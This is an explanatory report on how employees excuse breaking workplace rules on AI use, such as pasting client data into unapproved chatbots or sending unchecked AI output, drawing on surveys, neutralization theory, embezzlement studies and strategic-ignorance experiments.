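# How employees excuse bypassing AI oversight, and which workplace controls reduce it

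## What counts as bypassing AI oversight at work, and how common is it?

Employers and professions oversee AI at work by setting rules on which tools staff may use and which data they may enter, and by requiring a person to check the output before anyone relies on it. Some employees break the rules, for example by pasting a customer list into a free chatbot the company has not approved. Others use the approved tool but skip the check, for example by forwarding its summary of a document they never opened.

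Two bodies of criminology are relevant to this conduct. Neutralization theory describes the excuses that let people break a rule they accept without seeing themselves as wrongdoers. Situational crime prevention focuses on changing the immediate setting of an offence rather than the offender's character, for instance by making the offence harder to commit or easier to notice. Criminologists developed both by studying conduct that long predates chatbots, so evidence is needed to show how far either applies to AI use in offices.

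### Breaking the rules on use, and skipping the check

Employers' rules on AI use differ a good deal. The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use at work, lists some common restrictions: only certain departments may use the tool, staff must take training before getting access, they may not enter documents above a set level of confidentiality, and they may not freely share generated content outside the organization. For example, an account manager who pastes a client's confidential contract into a personal ChatGPT account to get a summary has used an unapproved tool and entered barred data. If she tells her manager that she wrote the summary herself, she has also concealed her use of AI.

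AI use without the employer's approval or knowledge is usually called shadow AI. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, and interviewees at 26 of them reported it. The researchers describe the people involved as authorised insiders, typically without malicious intent. Unapproved use is not always secret. In a survey of 1,003 employed Americans by the news site Cybernews, reported by MarketingProfs, 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved, yet 57% said their direct manager knew about it and supported it.

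Employees can also skip output verification, which means checking AI output against an independent source before using it or passing it on. An analyst who asks an approved tool for a market overview with references, and sends it to a client without opening any of them, has broken no rule about tools or data. Nothing on the company's network would look wrong, and blocking websites would not have helped. The consequences can still be serious. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) describes how Deloitte Australia apologised after a A$440,000 report for the federal government turned out to contain multiple AI-generated errors. The errors alone do not show whether nobody checked the report or somebody checked it badly.

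### Who needs an excuse

That last uncertainty matters because the same act can have different causes, and only a person who knowingly breaks the rule has anything to excuse.

Many employees do not know their employer's rules on AI. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes a software organisation where 41 of 65 respondents were not aware of any AI policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and 6 knew of one and followed it. These answers do not establish that a policy existed or that anyone broke one. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers do not know which AI tools their employer has approved, and that only 21% recall a warning about AI policy. In other cases, the employer makes the rule only after the incident. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites Samsung's 2023 ban on generative AI as a standard example of the danger of shadow AI, but Samsung imposed the ban after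 discovering that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. The uploads may have broken a confidentiality rule, but they did not break the ban because it did not yet exist.

Other people know the rule and mean to follow it, but make an honest error, such as mistaking a confidential file for a public one or checking a figure against last year's table. Automation bias is harder to classify. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, often without noticing that there was a choice to make. Someone who wasn't aware of deciding to skip the check has no guilt to excuse, at least until a colleague finds the mistake.

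Employees also work around rules that they cannot follow and still do their jobs. One participant in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, described resorting to AI because searching for a chat message by keyboard held up a live meeting. People who work around a rule for this reason know the rule and may offer excuses that sound like anyone else's, but arguing with those excuses doesn't remove the obstacle.

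The remedy depends on the cause. Telling people the rule helps those who did not know it. Clearer file labels or a second reader may reduce honest errors, and automation bias calls for something that interrupts people as they accept the AI's output. A workaround calls for a better rule or a better tool. Addressing the excuse makes sense only when the employee knowingly broke the rule. These cases are hard to separate in practice, especially when an employee suspects that a tool is off limits and deliberately avoids asking.

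### Written policy, exhortation and design change

Employers can respond in three broad ways. A written policy states what staff may and may not do. Exhortation tries to get them to comply by persuasion alone, through training, reminders, pledges, codes of conduct and appeals to conscience. A design change alters what is possible, easy or visible when staff act.

A control counts as a design change if it would still work on someone who ignored its message. A banner above the chat window asking staff not to paste client data fails this test, because an employee who has stopped reading banners will paste the data anyway. Software that strips account numbers out of a prompt before it leaves the company passes. A box to tick beside "I have checked this output" fails, because an employee can tick it without checking anything. A form that will not submit until the employee has attached the source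 passage for each claim does better. A determined person can still attach rubbish, but doing so takes some work, and a reviewer can see it.

Some measures combine a design change with exhortation. If staff must finish a course before their login works, the locked login is a design change and the course is exhortation, so a later fall in violations would not show which one caused it. A written policy on its own fails the test, but the other responses depend on it, because without a stated rule there is no breach to excuse and no agreed limit for a software filter to enforce.

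### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

The broadest figures on how often this happens come from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, of whom 32,352 were in work. Those who used AI in their jobs answered questions that began "At your work, how often have you…", on a scale from never to very often.

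| What the employee had done | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 56% | 13% | 31% | 44% |
| Uploaded company information into a public AI tool | 52% | 14% | 34% | 48% |
| Avoided revealing the use of AI tools | 39% | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 34% | 24% | 42% | 66% |

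In addition, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The same share had used AI tools without knowing whether they were allowed to. This group must include both people who never thought about it and people who preferred not to find out.

Among employees who use AI, 44% had broken a policy and 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Because 27% of all employees in the survey said they never intentionally use AI at work, these figures come to roughly 32% and 48% of the whole workforce.

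Press accounts have distorted some of these numbers. In *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it*, Desmarais (2025) told Euronews readers that most employees admit they do not fact-check AI results before using them. In the survey, 66% admitted having done this at least once, and more than a third of those chose "rarely". When asked separately about critical engagement, including verifying accuracy before use, about half said they did such things most of the time or always, and about one in twenty said never. The Australian results also cause confusion because the country summary in University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives 57% for unevaluated output and 59% for mistakes, while the global figures are 66% and 56%.

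University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 57% of employees hide their use of AI *and* present its work as their own, but the main text of the full report has *or* instead of *and*. Neither version can be right as a count of people, because 61% had avoided revealing their use and 55% had passed off AI content as their own. At least 61% must therefore have done one or the other, and at most 55% can have done both. The 57% is probably some kind of average of the two answers, and the 61% is the safer figure to quote for concealment.

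This is a careful survey. The team matched its national samples to official statistics on age, gender and region, had the questions translated and back-translated, and excluded inattentive respondents. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that people over 65 are slightly underrepresented in eight countries and urban residents are overrepresented in three, but neither should matter much for questions about office work. KPMG, which advises clients on trustworthy AI, paid for part of the research, though the university researchers ran the study independently.

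Breaches of policy, including uploads, were most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy guiding its use (56%). They were less common where there was no policy (33%) or the employee did not know of one (38%). Gillespie and colleagues take this as a sign that bans may be ineffective. That is possible, but it is also easier to contravene a policy that exists, and employers with a lot of risky AI use have more reason to write one. These explanations cannot be separated using a survey taken at a single point in time.

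### Other surveys, and what self-report can bear

The password-management company 1Password commissioned a survey of 5,200 desk workers in six countries. Its report, *The Access-Trust Gap* (2025), found that 27% had used AI applications that their company had not bought or approved. Among the 4,198 whose employer had an AI policy, 37% said they followed it only "most of the time", and 1Password concludes that these employees "actively and knowingly disregard policy" whenever that is convenient. The answer does not support that conclusion, because someone who broke the policy once, or who finds it vague, could also honestly answer "most of the time".

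Some employees may not have known they were breaking a rule, since 11% of ordinary knowledge workers in the survey did not know what their company's AI policy was, compared with 1% of IT and security staff. But of the 1,709 employees who had downloaded apps of any kind without checking with IT, only 4% gave not knowing they had to check as a reason. That finding concerns office software in general, but it suggests that ignorance of the rule does not fully explain the behavior. The press release from 1Password (2025) leads with 25% for unapproved AI and 33% for not always following policy, which are North American results often cited as global ones.

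A 2026 survey by PagerDuty, which sells AI operations software, found that two-thirds of office professionals had used AI at work despite believing that company policy did not permit it, according to HRreview's *Staff turn to unauthorised AI as demand outpaces workplace policies*. The survey's wording comes close to isolating knowing breaches, which the Melbourne question does not do. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* adds that some of these professionals used personal devices to hide their AI use.

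These results are hard to reconcile. HR Dive reports a 2025 survey by Anagram, a security training company, in which 45% of respondents had used banned AI tools. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees used "personally sourced" tools in May 2026, a phrase that includes plenty of use no employer objected to. Every forbidden tool is also unapproved, so fewer people should admit to using forbidden tools than unapproved ones. Yet PagerDuty's figure of two-thirds for use that employees believed was forbidden is well above 1Password's 27% for unapproved applications, and also above Cybernews's 59%. Differences in who answered, when, and how they understood the question must account for much of the variation, and no single percentage for "employees who break AI rules" deserves much confidence.

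Even a perfect survey of this type would not show how often employees fail to check AI output. Suppose two colleagues each use AI 200 times in a year, and one skips the check once while the other skips it every time. Both have "relied on AI output without evaluating it", so a control that cut the second person's violations from 200 to one would not change the headline figure. Judging whether a control works requires the number of violations per task or per month, before and after it is introduced.

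Self-reports also misclassify people in both directions. Gillespie and colleagues warn that respondents may play down conduct that looks bad, even in an anonymous survey. In their data, 63% had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, while 47% admitted to doing so themselves. The gap is consistent with underreporting, though many people may have noticed the same offender. Employees also can't report breaking a rule they don't know about. Training may teach them to recognise their own violations, which may partly explain why employees with AI training reported more inappropriate and complacent use than those without (63% against 46%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, but training may also make people careless.

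Many of the survey sponsors sell products or services meant to address the problem. 1Password sells access controls, Anagram sells training, and CalypsoAI, the source of the figures in National Law Review's *Rogue AI Usage and High-risk Data Processing Runs Rampant*, sells AI security. Their commercial interest probably affects which questions they ask and which number they put in the headline, though it does not make the answers false. Even so, CalypsoAI's results are milder than Melbourne's. In its survey, 29% had sent something AI-generated with little or no review, and 25% had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to. Records of the accounts that employees use on company networks do not depend on memory or candour, but they do not show whether the employee knew the rule.

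## How does neutralization theory explain rule-breaking by people who accept the rule?

Neutralization theory began as an explanation of juvenile delinquency. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) argued that delinquents do not act as if they believe crime is right. Many criminologists in the 1950s held that delinquents belonged to a subculture whose values were the reverse of respectable ones, so that a boy who stole a car was doing what his group thought right. Someone punished under a law he rejects should feel indignant, but many young offenders felt guilt or shame when the police caught them. They often admired honest people, and they had limits, such as not stealing from friends, which would be odd if they thought theft was good.

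Sykes and Matza conceded that much of the evidence that delinquents feel guilt came from clinical cases and from the impressions of people who worked with young offenders. Their paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no new data. Its lasting contribution was to shift the question to how people break laws they believe in, which criminologists have to explain if delinquents share most of the values of the people around them.

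The same puzzle arises in offices. In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a consulting firm has half an hour left to finish a client report. The firm allows client data only in its approved AI tool and requires staff to check every AI summary against the source before sending it. She thinks both rules are sensible, but she pastes the client's sales file into her personal chatbot account, copies the summary into the report and sends it without checking any figures.

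An employee who keeps quiet about breaking a rule may feel guilty, or she may think the rule is silly and fear her manager, so her silence alone doesn't show what she thinks of the rule.

### How an excuse suspends the rule

Sykes and Matza observe that moral rules have exceptions. The rule against killing does not protect an enemy soldier in combat, but it does once he is a prisoner. Criminal law also has exceptions, including self-defense, necessity and insanity. Sykes and Matza argue that delinquents add exceptions that no court would accept, which lets them break a rule on one occasion and still believe in it.

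In the analyst's case, the process would run like this:

1. She accepts the rule. If she thought it pointless, she would have nothing to excuse to herself and would only have to weigh the risk of getting caught.
2. Pressure arrives. She has thirty minutes and a long file, and the chatbot is open in another tab.
3. She expects to feel guilty if she uses it, and she expects her colleagues to disapprove. On most days that is enough to stop her.
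4. An excuse occurs to her: "There's no other way to get this done by five." She still thinks the rule is a good one, but she no longer thinks it applies this afternoon.
5. She pastes in the file and sends the summary.
6. Nothing bad happens. The next time she is short of time she already has the excuse, and it takes less pressure to make her use it.

The theory depends on the excuse coming before the act. "Rationalization" commonly means a story someone tells afterwards to avoid blame. Sykes and Matza accepted that people do this, but argued that the same words can also come first and deflect disapproval in advance. Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, treat neutralization and rationalization as the same thing because so much of the literature already does. A study of "neutralizations" may therefore be about excuses that people gave only when asked.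 Researchers still dispute how often the excuse comes first.

Even people who excuse themselves before breaking a rule may feel some guilt afterwards. Sykes and Matza thought many offenders did, so the analyst's bad conscience on Friday morning would be consistent with the theory.

### Drift

Matza developed the idea in his 1964 book *Delinquency and Drift*. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *David Matza*, an obituary by two colleagues, he complained that the leading theories "explained too much delinquency". If a neighborhood or subculture compelled boys to commit crimes, they would commit them constantly, but most of them obeyed the law most of the time. Matza argued instead that young people drift into delinquency and usually drift out again.

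Drift is the temporary state in which a rule no longer restrains someone who still accepts it in general. *High-Risk Deviant Decisions* (Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues, 2021), which applies the idea to employees and auditors, borrows a description of drift as "an episodic relief from moral restraint". Drift does not produce an offense by itself. Matza held that the person must also have the will to commit it. Everyone in the analyst's office could tell themselves that the deadline leaves no choice, but most of them will not paste a client's file anywhere. The excuse removes the analyst's moral restraint, and her wish to finish on time motivates her to break the rule.

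If this is right, the same analyst may break the data rule on Thursday and follow it carefully on Friday. Employers may find that no particular type of person breaks AI rules, or that the type includes most of their staff. Matza also thought that when juvenile courts singled out some youths for punishment, the resentment could help those youths drift further. A firm that reprimanded the analyst for something its partners do every day might have the same effect on her.

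### The seven techniques

Sykes and Matza described five kinds of excuse, or "techniques of neutralization". Later researchers added many more, two of which matter for office work. In the metaphor of the ledger, which Carl Klockars described in 1974, good conduct earns credit that a person can spend on a lapse. In William Minor's defense of necessity, the person claims that breaking the rule was the only practical option. The analyst has broken two rules, and the same technique can sound quite different for each.

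| Technique | What it claims | On pasting the client's data | On skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Something outside me caused this | "Nobody ever showed me how to do this in the approved tool." | "If the numbers are wrong, that's the chatbot's doing." |
| Denial of injury | It does no real harm | "It's a sales table. Nobody will ever look at it." | "It's only a summary. A small slip won't hurt anyone." |
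| Denial of the victim | The injured party deserves it, or is nobody in particular | "This client leaks its own data every other month." | "They gave us half an hour, so they get half an hour's work." |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The people who would blame me are no better | "The partners use their own accounts all day." | "My manager has never checked a figure in his life." |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I owe more to someone else than to this rule | "The team could lose this account if we're late." | "Sam promised them five o'clock and I won't let Sam down." |
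| Metaphor of the ledger | My good record covers it | "I've followed the data rules for three years." | "I checked every line of the last six reports." |
| Defense of necessity | I have no other practical choice | "I can't read all this by five." | "I can check it or send it on time, not both." |

Denial of responsibility and necessity are similar, but in the first the analyst says the choice was not really hers, while in the second she admits choosing and says the alternatives were worse. Denial of the victim has two versions. The better-known one treats the offense as revenge, as when a boy robs a shopkeeper he considers a crook. But Sykes and Matza also observed that offenders are less troubled by a victim who is absent, unknown or abstract. This version fits AI use better, since the people whose purchases are listed in the client's file are strangers to the analyst and will probably never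 find out.

An excuse can also be true. The approved tool may really be slow, and the partners may really be hypocrites. Sykes and Matza focused on whether an excuse deflects blame, but an employer can't set aside whether it is justified as easily as they did.

The difficulty shows up when researchers turn the techniques into survey questions. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) studied breaches of company information security policy using statements that covered six of the seven techniques, leaving out denial of the victim. One statement about necessity is that a violation is all right "when you are under a tight deadline", which is the analyst's situation. One about denial of responsibility is that it is OK "if you aren't sure what the policy is". Someone could agree with the second statement as an excuse, or because they think it is unfair to blame people for breaking rules nobody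 has explained to them.

The techniques also overlap. In Siponen and Vance's data, people who accepted one tended to accept the others, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest correlation was between necessity and higher loyalties. That makes sense, since someone with a deadline can say both "I had no choice" and "I did it for the client." The overlap makes it hard to tell from a survey which of the two led someone to break the rule.

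Kaptein and van Helvoort collected 1,251 different neutralizations from the academic and professional literature and sorted them into 60 types. They observe that excuses differ in how much they concede. If the analyst says that the file contained nothing sensitive, she admits nothing, and she can still blame the deadline when someone finds the customer names. If she starts with the deadline, she has already admitted breaking a rule. They add that people do not necessarily work through their excuses in this order.

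### Cressey's embezzlers

Sykes and Matza wrote about delinquent boys, who are very different from consultants with deadlines, but they drew on a slightly older study of adults who stole in positions of trust. In *Other People's Money* (1953), the criminologist Donald Cressey reported on people imprisoned for embezzlement and similar thefts of money that employers or clients had entrusted to them. He interviewed about 125 men in three prisons, repeatedly and at length, according to his *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory* (1952). He left out people who had taken a job in order to steal, so his subjects had all accepted their positions in good faith.

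Cressey concluded that three conditions had to be present. The person had a financial problem they felt unable to share with anyone, saw that they could solve it secretly by abusing their position, and had a way of describing the act that let them go on thinking of themselves as trustworthy. The most common description was that they were "borrowing" the money. Auditors now call these conditions the fraud triangle.

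Wells's *Corporate Fraud Handbook* (2017) quotes Cressey's finding that the important rationalizations were always present before the crime or, at the latest, during it, and that offenders often abandoned them afterwards. One would expect the opposite if people made up their excuses only to placate an accuser. Cressey also asked the men why they had not stolen earlier, or from earlier employers. Some answered that they had thought it dishonest then, but that "this time it did not seem dishonest at first".

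Cressey's evidence is suggestive, but all of it comes from convicted men recalling what they thought before their crimes. He had no comparison group of bookkeepers who had the same money troubles and the same excuse available but did not steal.

Cressey asked the men in at least four different ways where they had picked up the excuse, and in at least 80% of cases neither he nor they could identify a source. They had absorbed general ideas, for instance that cheating a large, impersonal corporation is not quite a crime. Cressey quotes an anthropologist's account of Buddhist fishermen in Burma who must not take life, and who explain that they only put the fish on the bank to dry. The techniques of embezzlement were ordinary too, since an accountant learns them by learning accountancy. Similarly, the analyst needs no special skill to paste a file, and she doesn't need a corrupt colleague to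 teach her to say that she was in a hurry.

Cressey gave excuses a larger role than Matza later did. In *The Differential Association Theory and Compulsive Crimes* (1954), he wrote that a person "acts because he has rationalized", and that the rationalization is itself the motive. For Matza, the excuse only makes the act possible. If Cressey is right, an employer who takes away the excuse also takes away the reason for acting. On Matza's account, an employee would still have a motive, such as wanting to finish by five, and may look for another excuse. Cressey's article offers his view as theory and does not test it against an account like Matza's.

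In the same article, Cressey reserves the word "motivated" for acts in which a person sees alternatives, plans, or thinks about how others will react, which excludes conduct that has become automatic. The analyst almost certainly hesitated before putting a client's file into her own account. She may not have hesitated at all before sending the summary unchecked, if the text read well and she had sent dozens like it. In that case, sending it would be automation bias, and neutralization theory would explain only her decision to put the file into her own account.

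Sixty years later, *Looking Back at Other People's Money* (Klenowski and Copes, 2013) repeated the study with 25 men in federal prison for occupational crimes. It found strong support for the role of excuses but little for the unshareable problem, which about half of the men never mentioned. This makes the theory easier to apply to AI use, where secret debts are seldom the problem. The analyst, for example, could have told her manager that she needed another hour. Both studies, however, are weakened by their reliance on prisoners' recollections.

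The claim that excuses come more easily with repetition has weaker support. Wells states it in the handbook as a fact of human nature, but it is his own remark, not one of Cressey's results. Cressey's long-term embezzlers give it some support. A few kept a record of what they took, mostly only at the start, and they went on calling it borrowing as the sums grew. Some eventually realised that they were in too deep and could no longer believe they were borrowing. In Cressey's account, they then either returned to their old standards or began to think of themselves as offenders. An analyst who pastes client data every week might instead stop thinking of it as a breach. By that point she would need no excuse, and neutralization theory would explain little about her behaviour.

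### Moral disengagement and cognitive dissonance

Kaptein and van Helvoort list psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement among the ideas that broadly match neutralization. Bandura's theory holds that people normally keep to their own standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't, but that certain habits of thought suppress this self-condemnation. Some of these habits, such as shifting responsibility, playing down the consequences and blaming the victim, are neutralization techniques under other names. Others have no clear counterpart among the original five techniques, including euphemism ("I just ran it through something") and flattering comparison ("at least I didn't email it to a competitor").

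The two theories differ most clearly in their predictions about shared work. Bandura's list includes diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group each feel less responsible because others are involved. If the analyst's report goes through four more people before it reaches the client, moral disengagement theory predicts that their involvement alone will make her more inclined to skip the check. Sykes and Matza's scheme could classify this as a denial of responsibility, but does not predict it.

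They also place different emphasis on how consistent people are. Researchers often measure moral disengagement as a tendency that some people have more of than others. If it is, the analyst who pastes client data should also be more likely to pad her expenses. Drift implies that the same person's behavior will vary more, depending on the day and which excuses are available. Following the same employees over several months and across several kinds of rule would help show which view is more accurate.

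Cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in the same year as Sykes and Matza's paper, is more general. It holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and that they try to reduce it by changing what they do, finding a justification, or changing what they believe. Sellmann (2024), a thesis on petty workplace crimes such as time fraud and skiving, joins the two theories by describing neutralization as a way employees reduce dissonance before they act. On that reading, the analyst anticipates the conflict and justifies the act in advance.

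Neutralization theory and dissonance theory disagree about what happens to the analyst's opinion of the rule after she breaks it. A second analyst might skip the same check because it is dull, with a whole afternoon free and no deadline to blame. Neutralization theory predicts that she is less likely to break the rule, since she has fewer excuses, and that if she does break it she will still think it a good rule. Dissonance theory predicts that her opinion will change more than the hurried analyst's, because she has no outside reason for what she did. By the following week she may sincerely believe that checking AI summaries is a waste of time. An employer could look for this change by asking staff what they think of the rule before and after a busy period, if it also knew who had broken it.

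## Do excuses cause violations, or only follow them?

Suppose the analyst who pasted her client's sales file into a personal chatbot account says afterwards that the file contained nothing sensitive. If she told herself this beforehand and would otherwise have held back, a clear "client confidential" label might have stopped her. If she thought of it only when her manager asked, the label would have changed her explanation but not prevented the breach.

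Excuses and violations can also occur together because something else causes both. An employee who cares little about data rules will probably break them more often and accept more excuses for doing so. Or an excuse may follow the first breach and make the next one easier. Removing the excuse would then reduce repeat breaches but not first ones.

Experiments give fairly good evidence that people behave worse when a situation offers them an excuse in advance, but these experiments involved small sums of money, not an employer's AI rules. Studies of employees show that those who accept excuses are also more willing to break security rules, but don't show whether the excuses or the willingness came first. It is therefore reasonable to infer that excuses cause breaches of AI policy, although none of these studies tested this directly.

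### Surveys of office security rules

The main evidence from offices predates chatbots and concerns things like passwords and USB drives. Siponen and Vance asked 111 security specialists in Finnish organisations which violations were most common and serious, and based three short scenarios on the 54 replies. In one, a manager called Pekka copies a customer database, including credit card numbers, onto an unencrypted USB drive to work on while travelling. Company policy forbids this, and Pekka knows a colleague recently got a reprimand for doing the same.

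Respondents estimated the chance that they would do what the character did. In the same questionnaire, they rated how much they agreed with six kinds of excuse, how likely and how serious various penalties would be, and how ashamed they would feel. The table shows how each rating correlated with their stated intention to break the policy, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

| What respondents accepted or expected | Correlation with intention |
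|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | 0.66 |
| Defense of necessity | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | 0.53 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | 0.34 |
| Shame | −0.26 |
| Formal penalties | −0.28 |
| Informal penalties, such as losing colleagues' respect | −0.30 |

Most of the excuses had a much stronger relationship with intention than the penalties did. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, add that the penalties in the earlier study no longer had a detectable effect once the analysis included excuses. Punishment may still matter, because people who expected formal penalties also tended to reject excuses, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.34. If fear of punishment makes them reject excuses, an analysis that holds excuses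 constant will hide part of punishment's effect.

Vance and colleagues then ran a larger survey at a single multinational company, with 615 employees in 48 countries. The company's security manager helped them write six scenarios about rules that staff often broke, and each respondent read one, chosen at random. Respondents said they were most likely to read confidential documents and least likely to use a portable drive from an unknown source. Management posted the invitation on company intranets, and about 12% of the estimated 5,000 people who saw it took part. Those who answered in the first week reported similar intentions to those who answered in the last, which is weak evidence that people who didn't respond would have answered similarly.

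In this survey, a person one standard deviation more accepting of excuses reported an intention 0.20 standard deviations higher, holding the other factors constant. The corresponding effect was −0.12 for shame and −0.47 for moral belief, the strongest predictor. Formal and informal penalties had no detectable effect overall, although informal penalties seemed to matter to respondents with more collectivist values.

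The survey measured moral belief with statements such as "It is morally right to do what [the scenario character] did". Someone who had found an excuse for the character would tend to agree that the character did nothing wrong, and the analysis would count that answer as moral belief. The two numbers therefore don't separate the effect of believing in the rule from the effect of having an excuse, so they don't show that excuses matter less than half as much as moral belief.

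In a small experiment within the survey, some randomly chosen respondents read a scenario stating that the character knew the act broke company policy. This had no detectable effect on what people said they would do. If only people who know they are breaking a rule need excuses, one might expect the reminder to deter some respondents. Perhaps most respondents already recognised the rules, which came from their own employer.

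### What a scenario study measures

A scenario study measures what people say they would do in an imagined situation. Researchers like the method because employees are more willing to judge a fictional character, such as Pekka, than to confess. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intention and not conduct, but defend this on the grounds that the two are generally strongly correlated. That may be true, but neutralization theory is about people under pressure who expect to feel guilty, and someone filling in a questionnaire for a prize draw has no client waiting and nothing to feel guilty about.

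The larger difficulty is that respondents gave their intentions and their opinions of excuses in one sitting, so their answers don't show which came first. A person who has just admitted that they would probably copy the database may then agree that violations are all right "to get a job done" to avoid looking bad to themselves, in which case the excuse followed the intention. Someone else may have copied files this way for years and slowly come to think it harmless.

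An excuse can correlate with violations without causing them. Suppose half the staff of an office copy files to unencrypted drives because the encryption software is slow, and all of them later decide that this does no harm. The other half never do it and think it is dangerous. A survey would find a perfect correlation between the excuse and the intention to copy files this way, even though every copier adopted the excuse only after copying files. If the employer persuaded the copiers that the practice was dangerous but left the slow software in place, many of them might well keep copying files.

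Siponen and Vance put the questions in their single questionnaire in random order and ran several statistical tests for bias caused by measuring everything in the same way. These precautions help check whether the correlations are too large, but they can't show whether the excuses or the violations came first.

The scenarios also contained excuses. Pekka expects that copying the data will save his company time and money. In another scenario, Seija leaves her workstation logged in because her manager told her to. Everyone who read that scenario saw the manager's order, so the results can't show how much it affected their answers. The researchers could have tested this by removing the order for a randomly chosen half of the readers, but they would still have learned only about intentions, not about what people do at work.

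### What employees say about their own violations

Interviews avoid some of these problems because they concern real conduct. For *New Insights into the Justifiability of Organizational Information Security Policy Noncompliance*, presented at a Hawaii conference in 2022, Soliman and Mohammadnazar interviewed 18 employees of a large Nordic university between 2016 and 2018. They note that other researchers had linked excuses to the use of unapproved software, the nearest office IT equivalent of shadow AI, but very few had asked employees to explain their violations in their own words.

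Each interview lasted about an hour, with the university's official security policy on the table or on a screen. Of the 18 interviewees, 14 denied responsibility in some way, 13 condemned the policy or the people who wrote it, and 13 said they had done no harm. Half said that breaking the policy had been necessary.

Many of those who denied responsibility did so only when they saw the policy and realised that they had never read it or had forgotten what it said. This is direct evidence that some excuses come afterwards, since an employee can't excuse herself in advance for breaking a rule she doesn't know about. Other excuses may have come before the violation. Soliman and Mohammadnazar interviewed one person who recalled thinking about looking up the policy but deciding not to because they trusted their own sense of right and wrong.

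Some of the excuses were also good criticisms of the rule. The university's policy barred all non-work use of its computers. One employee pointed out that anyone who obeyed it fully would have to carry two computers, and guessed that 95% of people broke it. Soliman and Mohammadnazar conclude that the security risk of personal use at this university did not outweigh its benefits, and that the rule might need correcting more than the staff did. They suggest treating excuses as "provisional pleas" until someone judges whether they are justified. They also quote the criminologists Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes, who warned in a 2005 review that assuming neutralizations are always bad oversimplifies the research.

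If a rule really is unworkable, it causes both the violation and the excuse. Persuading staff to stop making the excuse would leave the rule just as unworkable. An employer could easily make this mistake with AI, for example by campaigning against the excuse "I had no choice" when the approved chatbot can't open the files that staff need to summarise.

Eight interviewees said that the policy was a legal document meant to protect the university against a few difficult people, and that ordinary staff need not follow it to the letter. Soliman and Mohammadnazar classify this as a new neutralization technique. That classification is doubtful, because someone who sees a policy as a legal formality may not feel bound by it in the first place, and so would have nothing to neutralize.

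Vestman (2020) interviewed employees about their security breaches for a doctoral thesis in Finland, *Kriittinen analyysi neutralisoimisteorian soveltamisesta tietojärjestelmätieteessä* ("A Critical Analysis of the Application of Neutralization Theory in Information Systems Science"). She found that they did not necessarily use neutralization techniques to justify the breaches. She also argues that earlier studies left out the central assumptions of neutralization theory, so it remains unclear whether the theory explains security behaviour at all. Siponen, whose work with Vance is among the research she criticises, supervised the thesis.

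Cressey, by contrast, reported that the embezzlers he interviewed always had a rationalization. Stealing from an employer may need more excusing than sharing a password. Even if employees can break minor rules without an excuse, excuses might still make such violations more frequent. Interviews can't settle whether employees act without an excuse either, because an employee may have had one at the time and forgotten it, or never put it into words.

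### Choosing not to know

Researchers can test whether excuses change behaviour by giving an excuse to some people and not to others. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) did this with a game in which one player chooses between two options. Option A pays the chooser $6 and a stranger $1, while option B pays each of them $5. When choosers could see what both players would get, 74% took B, giving up a dollar to be fair.

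In a second version, choosers could see their own payments but not the stranger's. A coin toss had already decided whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or swapped. If they were swapped, the selfish option was also best for the stranger. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half didn't. In the games where the two players' interests conflicted, only 37% now chose the fair option, and everyone who hadn't clicked took the $6.

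A chooser who doesn't click to look can think that A may well be good for both players. The decision not to look comes before the choice of payment, so in this experiment people can't have made up the excuse after behaving selfishly. Analysts who suspect a chatbot is off limits and avoid asking are in much the same position.

The result might simply reflect that clicking takes effort and delays the payment. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the game with paper folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort and time. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. The share of fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%. However, only 27 of the 54 students made decisions, so these percentages are based on very few people.

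How often people choose ignorance depends heavily on whether they have to act to stay ignorant. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, 45% of choosers remained ignorant when they had to click to become informed, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Most people who stay ignorant by default are apparently unwilling to choose ignorance explicitly. Larson and Capra found a much higher rate of ignorance (53%) when both options required an action, but their small sample may explain the difference.

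A meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in games of this kind. On average, 40% of people avoided easily available information, and generous behaviour fell by 15.6 percentage points. This is less than half the fall in the original experiment, and the better guide to how much such an excuse usually matters.

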